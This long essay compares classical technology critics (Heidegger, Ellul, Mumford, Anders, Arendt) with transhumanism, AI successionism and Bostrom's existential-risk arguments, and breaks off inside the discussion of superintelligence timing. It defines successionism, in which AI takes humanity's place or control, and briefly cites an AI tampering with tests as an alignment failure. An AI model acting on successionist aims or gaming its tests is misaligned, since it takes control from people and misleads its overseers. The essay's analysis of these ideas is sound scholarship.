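# Transhumanism and AI successionism among AI risk thinkers, compared with classical pessimism about technology

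## What Heidegger, Ellul and Mumford argued, and the charges of nostalgia and humanism

Several philosophers and social theorists developed classical pessimism about technology in Europe and the United States between the 1930s and the 1970s. The best known are Martin Heidegger, a German philosopher, Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, and Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and machines. Günther Anders and Hannah Arendt, both German-born, also belong to this group. They criticized particular machines less than the way of life that develops around machines in general. They thought that technology changes how people see the world and what they want from it, and that treating technology as a neutral set of tools is therefore a mistake.

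Opponents of Heidegger, Ellul and Mumford accused them of nostalgia and humanism. The nostalgia charge is that they measured the present against an idealised past. The humanism charge is that they assumed, without defending the assumption, that human nature is fixed or that human beings have special worth.

Many of the best-known people who warn about technology today worry about artificial intelligence, and it is hard to accuse them of nostalgia. They want much longer lives, enhanced minds and eventually descendants who are no longer human in the present sense. Some would accept AI in humanity's place, and others welcome the replacement without warning about AI at all. Whether these views are the reverse of classical pessimism about technology depends on what the classical critics claimed.

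### Three accounts of modern technology

Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, accepted the usual definition of technology as a means to an end, but thought it missed the main thing. A means brings about an effect, so to understand means he turned to Aristotle's account of causes. In his example of a silver chalice, the silver, the shape, the rite the chalice serves and the silversmith are together responsible for it, and together they bring into view something that was not there before. He concluded that making things is a way of revealing them. Modern technology is also a way of revealing, but it puts a demand on nature to supply energy that people can extract and store. A windmill turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, whereas a mining company sees a tract of land as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal so that its heat is available on demand. The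 old wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine, but the hydroelectric plant makes the river itself a supplier of water power. Heidegger called things revealed in this way standing-reserve, meaning stock that waits for further use, and he called the whole way of revealing enframing (*Ge-stell*).

People fall under it as well. Heidegger's forester walks the same paths as his grandfather did, but whether he knows it or not, he now works for an industry that needs cellulose for paper and paper for newspapers. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives the more everyday example of people who take holidays to recharge their batteries so that they can be more productive afterwards. Heidegger feared that humanity would end up regarding everything as stock, itself included, while taking itself for "lord of the earth".

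Ellul (1912–1994) gave a sociologist's account of what he called technique, which he defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of activity. Machines are only one part of it. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay on Ellul's main book (1954, in English 1964 as *The Technological Society*), illustrates the idea with standardised tests in American schools. Once the tests are in place, everyone concerned works on raising the scores and stops asking what an education is for. Ellul held that technique is self-augmenting, because technical advances build on one another at a growing rate while the number of technicians rises. He also held that it is autonomous. He argued that industry and the armed forces took up automation because it had become possible, and that the economic and political reasons came afterwards.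 The thesis that technology develops by its own logic, and that human choices do little to steer it, is called autonomous technology. Ellul accepted that people run the machines and build the roads, but argued that they adapt to the demands of the machines and roads as they do so.

Mumford (1895–1990) set out his darkest thesis late in life, in the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970). He argued that the first great machine was made almost entirely of people. The kings of ancient Egypt, with their priests and scribes, drilled a huge labour force to do specialised work on command, and used it to build the pyramids. Mumford called this a megamachine, and he thought that twentieth-century states had rebuilt it with computers, nuclear weapons and modern bureaucracies. Because a megamachine is primarily a form of political power, Mumford's account, unlike Heidegger's, includes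 rulers who gain from the arrangement and could in principle lose their hold on it.

### The nostalgia charge

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, has challenged these critics more than most. He studied with Herbert Marcuse, who had studied with Heidegger. In *Heidegger, Marcuse and the Critique of Technology*, Feenberg asks whether such philosophers want everyone to go back to the premodern past.

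Heidegger's examples give some ground for the charge of nostalgia. He repeatedly compares an old thing with a new one (the windmill with the mine, the peasant's field with mechanised farming, the Rhine of Hölderlin's hymn with the Rhine of the power station) and presents the old one more favourably. But he denied wanting to bring the old things back. He wrote that thinking through what the Greeks thought is not "the absurd wish to revive what is past", and that saving a thing means more than keeping it going as it was. Feenberg grants that Heidegger proposes no return to the Greek worldview.

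Heidegger's one-line disclaimer does not fully answer the charge of nostalgia, because a critic can measure the present against an idealised past without wanting to live there. His political record strengthens the charge. Tabachnick, in *Heidegger's Essentialist Responses to the Challenge of Technology*, reads Heidegger's support for the Nazis in the 1930s as a call to recapture a pre-technological world by violence. Tabachnick also argues that Heidegger later changed his view of how to respond to technology but never his diagnosis of it. If so, Heidegger once combined the later essay's analysis with a programme of restoration, and the disclaimer does not remove the worry. Still, a reader can accept the diagnosis and reject the programme. Feenberg does something like this, and in *Critical Constructivism* he names Heideggerian phenomenology among the sources of his own position.

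The charge of nostalgia is weaker against Mumford, at least for the first half of his career. *Technics and Civilization* (1934) is a hopeful book that divides the history of machines into an age of wind, water and wood, an age of coal and iron, and a new age of electricity and light alloys that had only begun. Mumford loathed the coal towns and was fond of the medieval city, but he expected the best technology to come later and to be cleaner and better suited to human life. He lost much of this confidence after the Second World War and the atomic bomb. Because he changed his forecast in response to events in his lifetime, his later pessimism is not obviously nostalgic either.

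### The humanism charge

Heidegger could answer the charge of humanism because he had attacked humanism himself. In the "Letter on Humanism" (1947), he argued that every humanism, whether Roman, Christian or Marxist, assumes some account of what a human being is, usually an animal with reason added. He rejected that account because he thought it placed human beings too low. He called the human being the shepherd of Being, not the lord of beings. He meant that people are distinctive because the world can appear to them as meaningful, and that this gives them a task but no right to rule.

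The charge of humanism is partly wrong, because Heidegger has no fixed list of human traits that technology might damage. But he does give human beings a privileged place, arguably a higher one than the humanists did. On Tabachnick's reading, enframing threatens to hide a capacity that only humans have, the capacity to ask what it means for anything to be. Heidegger's writing on technology offers little to persuade someone who doubts that this capacity matters more than, say, the ability to suffer.

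Ellul and Mumford are more open to the charge about human nature, but also better able to answer it. Ellul treated freedom as an essential condition of human existence, and wrote that obeying many motives, and not reason alone, is a keynote of man. His grounds were ultimately theological. Mumford spent much of *The Myth of the Machine* arguing from prehistory that humans were makers of symbols, rituals and dreams before they were makers of tools, and that a society organised around tools therefore rests on a mistake about what kind of animal humans are. The charge was that these critics had no argument for their view of human nature. Mumford gave one, though prehistorians may dispute his evidence.

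### One essence, and nothing left to do

Feenberg's own main objection is that technology does not always carry the same values. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture for undergraduates, Feenberg (2003) calls the position of Heidegger and others substantivism, the view that technology carries a way of life with it, as a religion does, and cannot simply serve whatever values people already hold. He agrees that technology carries values, but says there is an obvious difference between efficient weapons and efficient medicines. He compares efficiency to a picture frame, which every picture in the museum has and which does not determine what the picture shows. If all technology had a single essence, he argues, the choice between designs would be trivial and there would be nothing for citizens to do. He points out that communities have fought nuclear plants in their neighbourhood,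 and that skilled users introduced email on the internet when the designers had not planned for it.

Reviewers said similar things about Ellul. One sociologist objected that nobody could falsify his thesis because it was largely true by definition, and the technology critic Evgeny Morozov has proposed giving up talk of technology "with a big T". P2P Foundation's *Technology, Modernity, and Democracy*, a wiki summary of Feenberg's work, also lists Mumford as an essentialist, but the label fits him badly. In a 1964 essay, Mumford distinguished authoritarian technics, which are large, centralised and powerful, from democratic technics, which are small and controlled by their users. He said that the two had existed side by side since the Stone Age, which is very nearly Feenberg's own point.

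The fullest defence of Heidegger is the philosopher Iain Thomson's *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* (2000), which answers the charge in Feenberg's *Questioning Technology* (1999) that Heidegger is essentialist, techno-phobic and nostalgic. Thomson makes three points. First, "essence" in Heidegger is closer to a verb than to a noun. It means the way things show up for people in a given period, and periods end. Second, enframing is a destiny in the sense of a path on which people find themselves, and Heidegger says that such a destining is "never a fate that compels". Third, *Gelassenheit*, the attitude that Heidegger recommends, means releasement or letting-be, whereas Feenberg had translated it as resignation and passivity. Thomson illustrates this attitude with the Amish, some of whom keep their cell phones in the outhouse overnight, and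 who try out a new device, sometimes for years, before they decide whether it will hold their community together or pull it apart.

The first point seems right, and Thomson notes that Feenberg ends his own book by asking for a historical concept of essence. The other two help less. The Amish can refuse a telephone, but they do not decide how telephones develop. In a passage that Thomson quotes, Heidegger denied that any group of statesmen, scientists or industrialists could "brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age". Heidegger (1977), in *The Turning*, adds that technology only seems to be a means in human hands. His view therefore leaves individuals and small communities something to do, but governments almost nothing. Thomson concedes part of this when he says that Heidegger's low opinion of democracy probably leaves no room for democratic control of technology. Tabachnick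 answers the charge of fatalism differently, arguing that a man who joined the Nazis in the hope of overcoming technology was plainly not resigned to it. This reply is logically sound but does little to recommend Heidegger's position.

Ellul anticipated the complaint. In the introduction to his book he denied that he meant to show "that man is determined, or that technique is bad", and he called his forecast an extrapolation that might prove false if people pulled themselves together. He also wrote theological books about freedom and hope to balance the sociology, and later complained that no one read the two together. Wauzzinski (1994), in *Technological Pessimism*, had taken Ellul for a determinist until he read the theology. He then judged that charge superficial, though he still called Ellul a pessimist. This defence is limited because the hope comes from outside the society that Ellul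 describes. A reader without his faith has only the sociology and a late, rather vague proposal for an "ethics of nonpower", under which people would agree not to do everything they can.

### Transhumanism, successionism and some neighbouring terms

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present limits on human lifespan, mind and body. A transhumanist would, for instance, want a treatment that stopped ageing, not just one that made old age more comfortable. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More traces the modern philosophy to an essay he wrote in 1990, and stresses that transhumanists regard progress as possible and desirable but not inevitable. He expects that the same powerful technologies could also do great harm, so a transhumanist can consistently fear a particular machine.

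A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. More imagines someone whose neurons are replaced one by one with synthetic parts while their mind and personality stay the same. If that person then added memory and speed without limit, they would become a posthuman. Because the definition includes beings made by humans, it also covers an AI that was never a human brain. Two people can therefore both look forward to a posthuman future even if one intends to live in it and the other expects only machines.

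Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. It has two forms. In control successionism, AI steers the future instead of humans, whether or not humans survive. For example, people might live in comfort while AI systems settle every question of law, war and research without asking them. In experiential successionism, a world of AI minds without any humans could be at least as good as a human one. An example is a galaxy full of contented digital minds, long after the last person has died. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might want wise machines in charge because they would look after people, while someone else might value digital happiness as much as human happiness but be appalled at the idea of AI seizing power.

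Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A system that outdid the best physicists, generals and novelists at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it excels at only one game. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or humanity intend. If engineers reward a program for passing tests, and it learns to tamper with the tests instead of writing working code, that is a small alignment failure.

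### What an inversion could reverse

The claim that AI-risk thinkers "invert" classical pessimism could refer to at least three things: whether they welcome or distrust technology, whether they think it develops by its own logic or by human choice, and what standard they use to measure loss. They could differ from the classical pessimists on one of these without differing on the others.

A chart in Feenberg's lecture separates the first two. It sorts theories by whether people can control technology and by whether technology carries values of its own.

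| | People cannot steer technology | People can steer technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism (Marx, post-war modernisation theory); usually optimistic | Instrumentalism (technology as a mere tool); the liberal faith in progress |
| Technology carries values | Substantivism (Heidegger); critical | Critical theory (Feenberg); critical of the present, hopeful about reform |

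The people in both boxes of the left-hand column believe that technology is autonomous, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, is a recent example. The New Atlantis observes that he thinks of technology as something like an organism with urges of its own, much as Ellul did, but that he is in favour of it. Unlike Kelly, More disagrees with Ellul on both points, since he welcomes technology and insists that progress depends on what people do.

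What counts as a loss is a separate question. More writes that transhumanists do not regard human nature "as having any claim on our allegiance". On that view, the great loss would be a future in which nobody ever got beyond the human condition. Suppose two people sign the same petition against a new AI system, one fearing that it will take over decisions people ought to make for themselves, and the other that it will kill everyone who might otherwise have lived for a thousand years. They agree about the system, and may even agree that no government can stop it, but the second person judges the loss by a standard Ellul would not have accepted.

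Five questions help to keep these things apart from one thinker to the next.

1. What does the thinker fear? Heidegger put lethal machines second. In his view the real injury had already happened, to the way people understand themselves. Mumford worried about nuclear weapons in the most literal sense.
2. Who counts as an heir? For the most part the classical critics took it for granted that human children would inherit the world, although Ellul did discuss schemes for remaking the human being.
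3. Does technology follow its own course? Ellul came closest to a plain yes. Mumford closed *The Myth of the Machine* by insisting that people could walk out of the technocratic prison as soon as they chose to.
4. What must survive? For Heidegger it was the possibility of seeing the world as something other than stock, and for Ellul it was freedom.
5. What would delay cost? The classical critics hardly considered this. Ellul's ethics of nonpower asks people to leave some of their powers unused and makes no entry for what they would forgo. To someone who expects technology to abolish ageing, each year of waiting has a death toll.

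## What Ellul, Anders and Arendt said about remaking the human being

The hope of redesigning human beings is older than the modern transhumanism that More traces to 1990. Anders in 1956, Arendt in 1958 and Ellul in 1964 each attacked proposals by scientists or engineers to alter the human body, heredity or feeling. In these texts, none of them argued simply that people should stay as they are.

### Ellul and the scientists of the year 2000

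In the closing pages of the English edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul discussed forecasts by American and Russian scientists about life in the year 2000, which the Paris weekly *L'Express* had printed in 1960. Some of the scientists expected knowledge to pass from machines to the brain without effort, attention or even consciousness. The forecasts also included a ban on natural reproduction and a stable population made up of the highest human types. The geneticist Hermann Muller described how doctors could fertilise a selected egg with selected sperm in the laboratory and place it in another woman's womb. Other forecasters expected to reshape emotions, desires and thoughts, to forbid people to raise their own children, and to persuade them not to have any.

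As The New Atlantis points out, Ellul thought the forecasters were naive mainly about the social changes their inventions would require, rather than about the science. He asked how anyone would spread a population four times as large evenly over the earth, or make national borders disappear. After a hundred and fifty years, he wrote, industrial societies had still not solved the problems that came with coal and electricity. He thought only a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship could solve the far harder problems ahead, and that the scientists did not notice how this contradicted the triumph of freedom they promised.

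Ellul then asked what it was for. The forecasters wanted to make human nature "nobler, more beautiful, and more harmonious", but gave no criteria for these qualities. They planned to keep the genetic mutations they considered most favourable. Ellul suspected that they would appoint themselves judges, and doubted that they would find a Rimbaud or a Nietzsche worth preserving.

Ellul expected most of his contemporaries to answer that all this would make people happy. His reply used one of the forecasters' own claims. A specialist in nervous diseases had predicted that doctors would be able to modify emotions and desires at will, as they already did crudely with tranquillisers. If so, they could make a person feel happy even in the worst privation. But then nobody would need comfort, hygiene, knowledge or good food to be happy, and happiness could not be the reason for building the technology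 that supplies them. Ellul concluded that the planners could no longer say what the technology was for.

This reply succeeds against anyone who values only the feeling of happiness and still wants the rest of the programme, but not against someone who values knowledge or health for its own sake. Ellul assumes only that people who propose to change everybody should be able to say what the change is for and who will judge whether it is an improvement. Most transhumanists would probably accept that, and it does not depend on a fixed human nature.

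Ellul's argument about dictatorship is weaker, because it assumes that the remaking must be universal and centrally planned. Laboratory fertilisation, the technique Muller was counting on, has since become an ordinary medical service for couples who want a child, and it did not require a dictatorship. Ellul could answer that people can lose their freedom without a dictator. Elsewhere in the book he describes a factory worker worn out by keeping up with a machine. An efficiency expert saves the worker's energy by turning his movements into reflexes. A psychologist finds this inhuman and draws up a programme for the worker's whole life, which makes things easier for him if he follows its rules exactly. Both experts mean well, but they deal with the mismatch between worker and machine by adjusting the worker.

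### Anders and the shame of being born

In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("the obsolescence of the human"), Anders (1956) asked how this mismatch feels to the person. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology* (2019) notes that he had studied with Heidegger and was Arendt's first husband. He spent part of the war in exile in California. The book's first essay opens with his diary for March 1942, which describes a visit to an exhibition of new machinery with a companion he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started to run, T. lowered his eyes, stopped talking and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such "heavy, graceless, and obsolete instruments" with him (English wording from Political Theology's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*). T. did not speak again until long after they had left.

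Anders called this feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humankind. In Anders's account, the self-made man of the nineteenth century was proud of owing everything to himself. That man's successor sees machines that engineers have calculated down to the last detail, is ashamed to owe his existence to the blind and very old-fashioned process of conception and birth, and wants to be a product too.

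When Anders read his diary entries to others, some objected that people made the machines and ought to be proud of them. Anders replied that ninety-nine in a hundred people had no part in inventing the machines, and that a factory worker does too small a fraction of the work to recognise himself in the result. He said most people meet products as goods in a shop, many of which they cannot afford. In the translation given in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026), these goods are "proof of one's own insufficiency". Another objection was that nobody had ever observed this kind of shame. Anders answered that people hide their shame, often by acting as if nothing were wrong. This may well be true, but it makes his claim very hard to test, especially as T. never said what he was feeling.

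Anders discussed an American air force instructor who told his cadets that the human being, measured by the tasks ahead, was a "faulty construction". Anders observed that only someone who already judges the body as a machine part can call it a bad construction. He then developed the instructor's point of view with some sympathy. Engineers rebuild their machines constantly, but the person who builds rockets has practically the same body as a cave dweller, so the machines look free and adaptable while the people look rigid. Anders wrote that when Icarus falls today, it is because Icarus himself has failed, not the wax in his wings.

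Anders saw people seek a remedy in making themselves more like their products. He called this by the English phrase "Human Engineering." In his examples, trainees are exposed to extreme cold, low pressure or centrifugal force because operating some machine requires them to withstand it. The trainers find the point that the body can only just bear, drill the trainee until enduring it becomes a habit, and then move the limit a little further. The trainee may learn to do something superhuman, such as making one exact movement at a great height and speed. But Anders considered the result subhuman, because the machine requires only that one skill and the designers treat the rest of the person as a leftover they have to put up with.

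People have another defect compared with well-made products, which is that they perish. A burnt-out light bulb survives in a sense, because an identical bulb can take its place. Anders visited a dying man in a Californian hospital who asked whether the doctors could "preserve" people, as one preserves fruit, and complained that they had no "spare men" either. His last words were "Isn't it a shame?" Anders took the word literally and concluded that the man was ashamed of being a single perishable item. But in everyday English the phrase only means that something is a pity, and the man may have been sorry to die. His talk of preserving and replacing people still brings him closer than T. or the instructor to wanting what transhumanists want.

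Anders expected readers to take him for a conservative. When he criticised the flood of images at a conference, a member of the audience called him a "romantic reactionary". In the essay on shame he denies that the human species should stay as it is. Nature keeps changing species, he argues, and something is not obligatory just because it exists. He objects to people altering themselves for the sake of their machines and taking the machines as their model, because they then stop treating themselves as the measure and give up part of their freedom. *The Best Books of 2025* (RealClearBooks, 2025) calls him "no nostalgist", and this passage supports that judgement.

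Anders's argument depends on the factual premise that people who remake themselves are trying to meet a standard set by machines, and the moral premise that human beings should set their own standard. The charge of humanism has some force against the moral premise, since he ranks human beings above their products and says little to defend the ranking. He even admits that moral ideas have no roots in nature, and compares them to cut flowers that matter only to humans.

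### Arendt on the exchange of a gift

Hannah Arendt's objection is more political. The prologue to *The Human Condition* (1958) begins with the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik the year before. One American reporter welcomed the launch as a first step in the escape from humanity's imprisonment on earth. Arendt found it extraordinary that anyone should call the earth a prison, when it may be the only place in the universe where human beings can move and breathe without artificial help. She saw the same desire to escape in attempts to create life in a test tube and in plans, closely resembling the scheme Ellul attacked, to produce superior people from frozen germ plasm. She suspected that a similar wish lay behind the hope of living far beyond a hundred years.

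The scientists promised to produce this future man within a century. Arendt wrote that he seemed to be possessed by "a rebellion against human existence as it has been given". She described that existence, in secular terms, as a free gift from nowhere, which he wants to exchange for something he has made himself. She had no doubt that science would be able to make the exchange, just as it could already destroy all life on earth. For her the question was whether people wanted to use their knowledge this way. She called it a political question of the first order, and therefore not one to leave to professional scientists or professional politicians.

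Arendt distrusted the judgement of scientists here because modern science states its results in mathematics, and scientists can no longer translate all of them back into ordinary speech, while politics depends on people talking to one another. She warned that if people learn to do things they can no longer think or speak about, they will become slaves of their own know-how, at the mercy of any gadget that is technically possible. Ellul thought this loss of control had largely happened already, whereas Arendt treated it as a danger and responded in her book by trying to think about what people are doing.

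Arendt's political argument assumes only that everyone should have a say in a change to the conditions of everyone's life. Her description of the change as a rebellion suggests a stronger claim, that people should be grateful for, or at least accept, an existence that nobody gave them. She doesn't argue for this claim in the prologue. But she doesn't rely on a fixed human nature. In the book's first chapter, she doubts that people could ever know their own nature, and says that emigrants to another planet would still be human, even under conditions they had made themselves.

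### How far the transhumanist answer reaches

Transhumanists reply that people want longer and healthier lives because sickness and death are bad, not out of shame. Someone who takes an antibiotic does not envy manufactured things, and hardly anyone would call her a rebel against human existence. On this view, a treatment that stopped ageing would do more of the same good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, defends transhumanism in much this way.

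The reply gives Ellul the purpose he asked for, at least in medicine, since anyone can understand wanting to prevent deaths. His argument about happiness does not apply here, because a drug that makes a dying man cheerful does not keep him alive. But that death is bad does not settle which embryos or mutations are better than others, so Ellul's question about the judges remains. It is also no reason to add memory and speed without limit, as More's imagined posthuman does, unless the additions help to keep people alive. A transhumanist who wants them for another purpose still has to say what it is.

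The reply works against Anders in some cases but not in others. He partly foresaw it, granting that people might remake themselves in the hope of reducing their other miseries, but he answered that they were fighting one loss of freedom by adding another. His answer is plausible for a pilot whom the air force trains in a centrifuge. It is hard to apply to a patient who wants a cure for cancer so that she can see her grandchildren grow up, since she is not trying to match a machine. Anders did not object to altering the body as such, so he has no obvious reason to object to her treatment. He would have a better case against an office worker who accepts a brain implant only because she can no longer keep up with AI systems. He would also have a case against any successionist who thinks that humanity should make way for machines because they are better made.

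The transhumanist reply weakens Arendt's suspicion about the motive for extending life and gives citizens a strong reason to vote for the research, but it does not answer her political argument, because it does not show that researchers may go ahead without asking citizens. It also does not address an effect on the young. In the first chapter of *The Human Condition*, Arendt says that every newcomer can begin something new, and a society in which hardly anyone died would have to either find room for a growing population or have far fewer births. Transhumanists may reasonably think that centuries of life would justify this. Ellul asked whether the golden age might not be worth the blood and suffering of the transition, but he did not weigh that suffering against the deaths that a successful treatment would prevent.

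## Nick Bostrom: existential risk defined by a transhumanist

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who worked for many years at Oxford, has weighed the deaths that advanced technology might prevent against the deaths it might cause, a comparison that Ellul left out. His answers differ greatly depending on whom he counts. In 1998 he and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association. In 2002 he published a definition of existential risk, which became the central concept in the debate about AI, and most later discussion starts from that definition.

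### A descendant of humanism

In his own history of transhumanism, Bostrom traces the movement to Renaissance and Enlightenment humanism. In 1486 Pico della Mirandola described man as a creature without a ready-made form who must shape himself. Francis Bacon wanted science to improve the conditions of human life, and Condorcet asked in the eighteenth century whether the human lifespan had any fixed limit. Benjamin Franklin wished to be preserved in a cask of Madeira so that he could see America a hundred years later. Bostrom calls this tradition rational humanism because it relied on evidence and critical reason instead of revelation. He thinks transhumanism has at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche, whose overman was to emerge through personal growth and cultural refinement, not technology. He condemns the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century,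 which some critics regard as a closer ancestor of transhumanism.

Transhumanists can partly answer the charge of humanism by citing their descent from Pico, since a being without a ready-made form has no fixed nature to defend. But they keep the humanists' high opinion of reason. Heidegger complained that humanists saw the human being as an animal with reason added, and someone who proposes to add more reason still sees it that way. Bostrom lists the European philosophers' critiques of technology among the sources of what he calls bioconservatism, the view that people should not use technology to extend human capacities. The label does not fit Anders, who denied that the species should stay as it is.

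Transhumanists were discussing catastrophe well before AI companies existed. In 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler described machines that could build things atom by atom. He also wrote about the dangers and co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for them. Bostrom first presented his ideas about existential risk at a Foresight gathering. He then asked readers to comment on a draft, according to the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. The finished paper, *Existential Risks*, came out in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had founded as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

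### What the definition covers

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft affects one person, who can recover, while a genocide destroys a people but not all of humanity. He used "existential risk" for risks that are both global and terminal, and defined it as a danger that could "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

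This definition does not mention human beings. A posthuman civilisation would count as survival even if no member of *Homo sapiens* were left. It also covers disasters in which nobody dies, as Bostrom's four classes make clear:

- In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly, for example in a nuclear war.
- In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity can never become posthuman.
- In a shriek, posthumans do come into being, but realise only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
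- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything that people value.

The crunch shows how much transhumanism shaped Bostrom's definition. Suppose a world government permanently bans all research into ageing, brain implants and AI, and its subjects live in peace for a million years, with children, music and a life expectancy of eighty. Bostrom's classification puts this world in the same broad category as a nuclear war that kills everyone, although he need not think the two equally bad. Under his definition, it would also be an existential catastrophe if everyone followed Ellul's ethics of nonpower strictly enough and never stopped.

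Most people would want an argument for this. In the same paper Bostrom says that terminal risks threaten people's potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to". By that standard, whether the peaceful world is a catastrophe depends on what its inhabitants want. If they long to live for centuries, the ban deprives them of something they badly want. If they are content, Bostrom has to say that a posthuman life would be better whether or not they want one. He has argued elsewhere that human biology keeps people from many possible ways of living, thinking and feeling, some of which may be extremely worthwhile. That is a good reason to explore them, but a weaker reason to call it a catastrophe if nobody ever does, because nobody yet knows what they are like.

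The wording also fits badly with Bostrom's own example of an AI disaster. Programmers tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom lists this as a bang, the class in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. He ranks it fourth among the bangs, in a rough order of probability, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. But the machine comes from Earth, is more intelligent than the people it killed, and is still running. Excluding it because it is not alive might also exclude people who had copied their minds into computers, whom Bostrom wants to include. The problem with the calculating device is that nothing it does is worth anything to anybody, but Bostrom's definition includes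 no requirements for what a survivor has to be like.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a future in which digital minds compete economically and cheaper unconscious processes gradually take over the work of conscious ones. The result could be an enormously rich and inventive civilisation in which nobody feels anything, which he called "a Disneyland without children". For Bostrom, humanity's successors must include beings whose welfare matters, but those beings do not have to be human or biological. This leaves room for experiential successionism, but a successionist who accepted Bostrom's warning would have to know that the machines were conscious before handing the world over to them, and there is no agreed test for that.

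### Ten million years of delay for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the potential that an existential catastrophe would destroy. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to have about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation could surround each star with computers that perform a total of 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes roughly 10¹⁷. Together, the computers could simulate about 10³⁸ people at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

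Readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person can use his lower estimate. If ten billion biological humans lived around each star, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, although the argument so far seems to make speed the best goal for a utilitarian, who wants to produce as much well-being as possible. A delay loses a little of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom said that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years uses up a hundredth of it, and a one-percentage-point better chance of having that future is worth the same amount. By the same arithmetic,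 a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's first, second, third and fourth priority should be to reduce existential risk. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, he coined the phrase for the value lost through delay, but people now mostly use it for the value that extinction would destroy. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) broadened his conclusion, saying that many theories of value give even small reductions in existential risk an enormous expected value.

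The calculation depends on counting people who never exist as a loss. Many people would reject this. A couple who decide against a third child have not harmed that child, and it is not obvious that this changes when the number of missing children is 10³⁸. But anyone who thinks it would be bad if humanity died out painlessly next year, and not only because present lives would be cut short, already accepts something similar.

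Delay also has to be reasonably safe. A civilisation that waits for better AI safety may have a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares these background dangers with the one-off danger of launching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can do). In the model, waiting is worthwhile only while safety work reduces the AI risk faster than the other dangers accumulate. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent.

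Someone who accepts *Astronomical Waste* can wait even ten million years for a safe superintelligence, but cannot give it up forever if it is the only way to settle the galaxies. So even the most cautious version of Bostrom's view differs from that of a critic who thinks humanity would be better off without such machines.

### Counting only people now alive

In the last part of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considered the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, so the non-existence of a future person is no loss. He first supposed that nobody alive at the time could expect to share in the distant future. Extinction would then cut an average of about forty years from each of six billion lives, a loss he considered comparable to other great disasters such as poverty and disease. But if there was even a small chance that technology would soon stop ageing,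 those people might live for an extremely long time. They could miss out on this by dying in a catastrophe or by dying of old age before the breakthrough, so Bostrom said a person-affecting utilitarian should put more weight on the speed of technological progress.

For example, suppose that superintelligence is ready to launch today, with an 80 per cent chance of ending ageing and disease and a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Of the world's eight billion people, about 62 million die each year, or 170,000 a day. If the launch were delayed by a year, those 62 million people would lose their chance of being saved, but researchers would have time to make the launch safer.

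| | Risk at launch | People alive at launch | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch today | 20% | 8.000 billion | 6.400 billion |
| Wait a year, and the risk falls by half a point | 19.5% | 7.938 billion | 6.390 billion |
| Wait a year, and the risk falls by one point | 19% | 7.938 billion | 6.430 billion |

Waiting a year saves 30 million more people than it loses if the year's research lowers the risk by one percentage point, but loses ten million more than it saves if the reduction is only half a point. The break-even point is a little over six tenths of a point. Someone who counts future generations as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste* would wait in both cases, because even half a point is five million times the reduction that would justify a year's delay. That person could disagree with someone who counts only people alive today, even if both have the same hopes for superintelligence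 and the same estimate of the danger.

### The 2026 timing model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops the person-affecting case at length. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

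His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. He assumes people have forty years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only twenty years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

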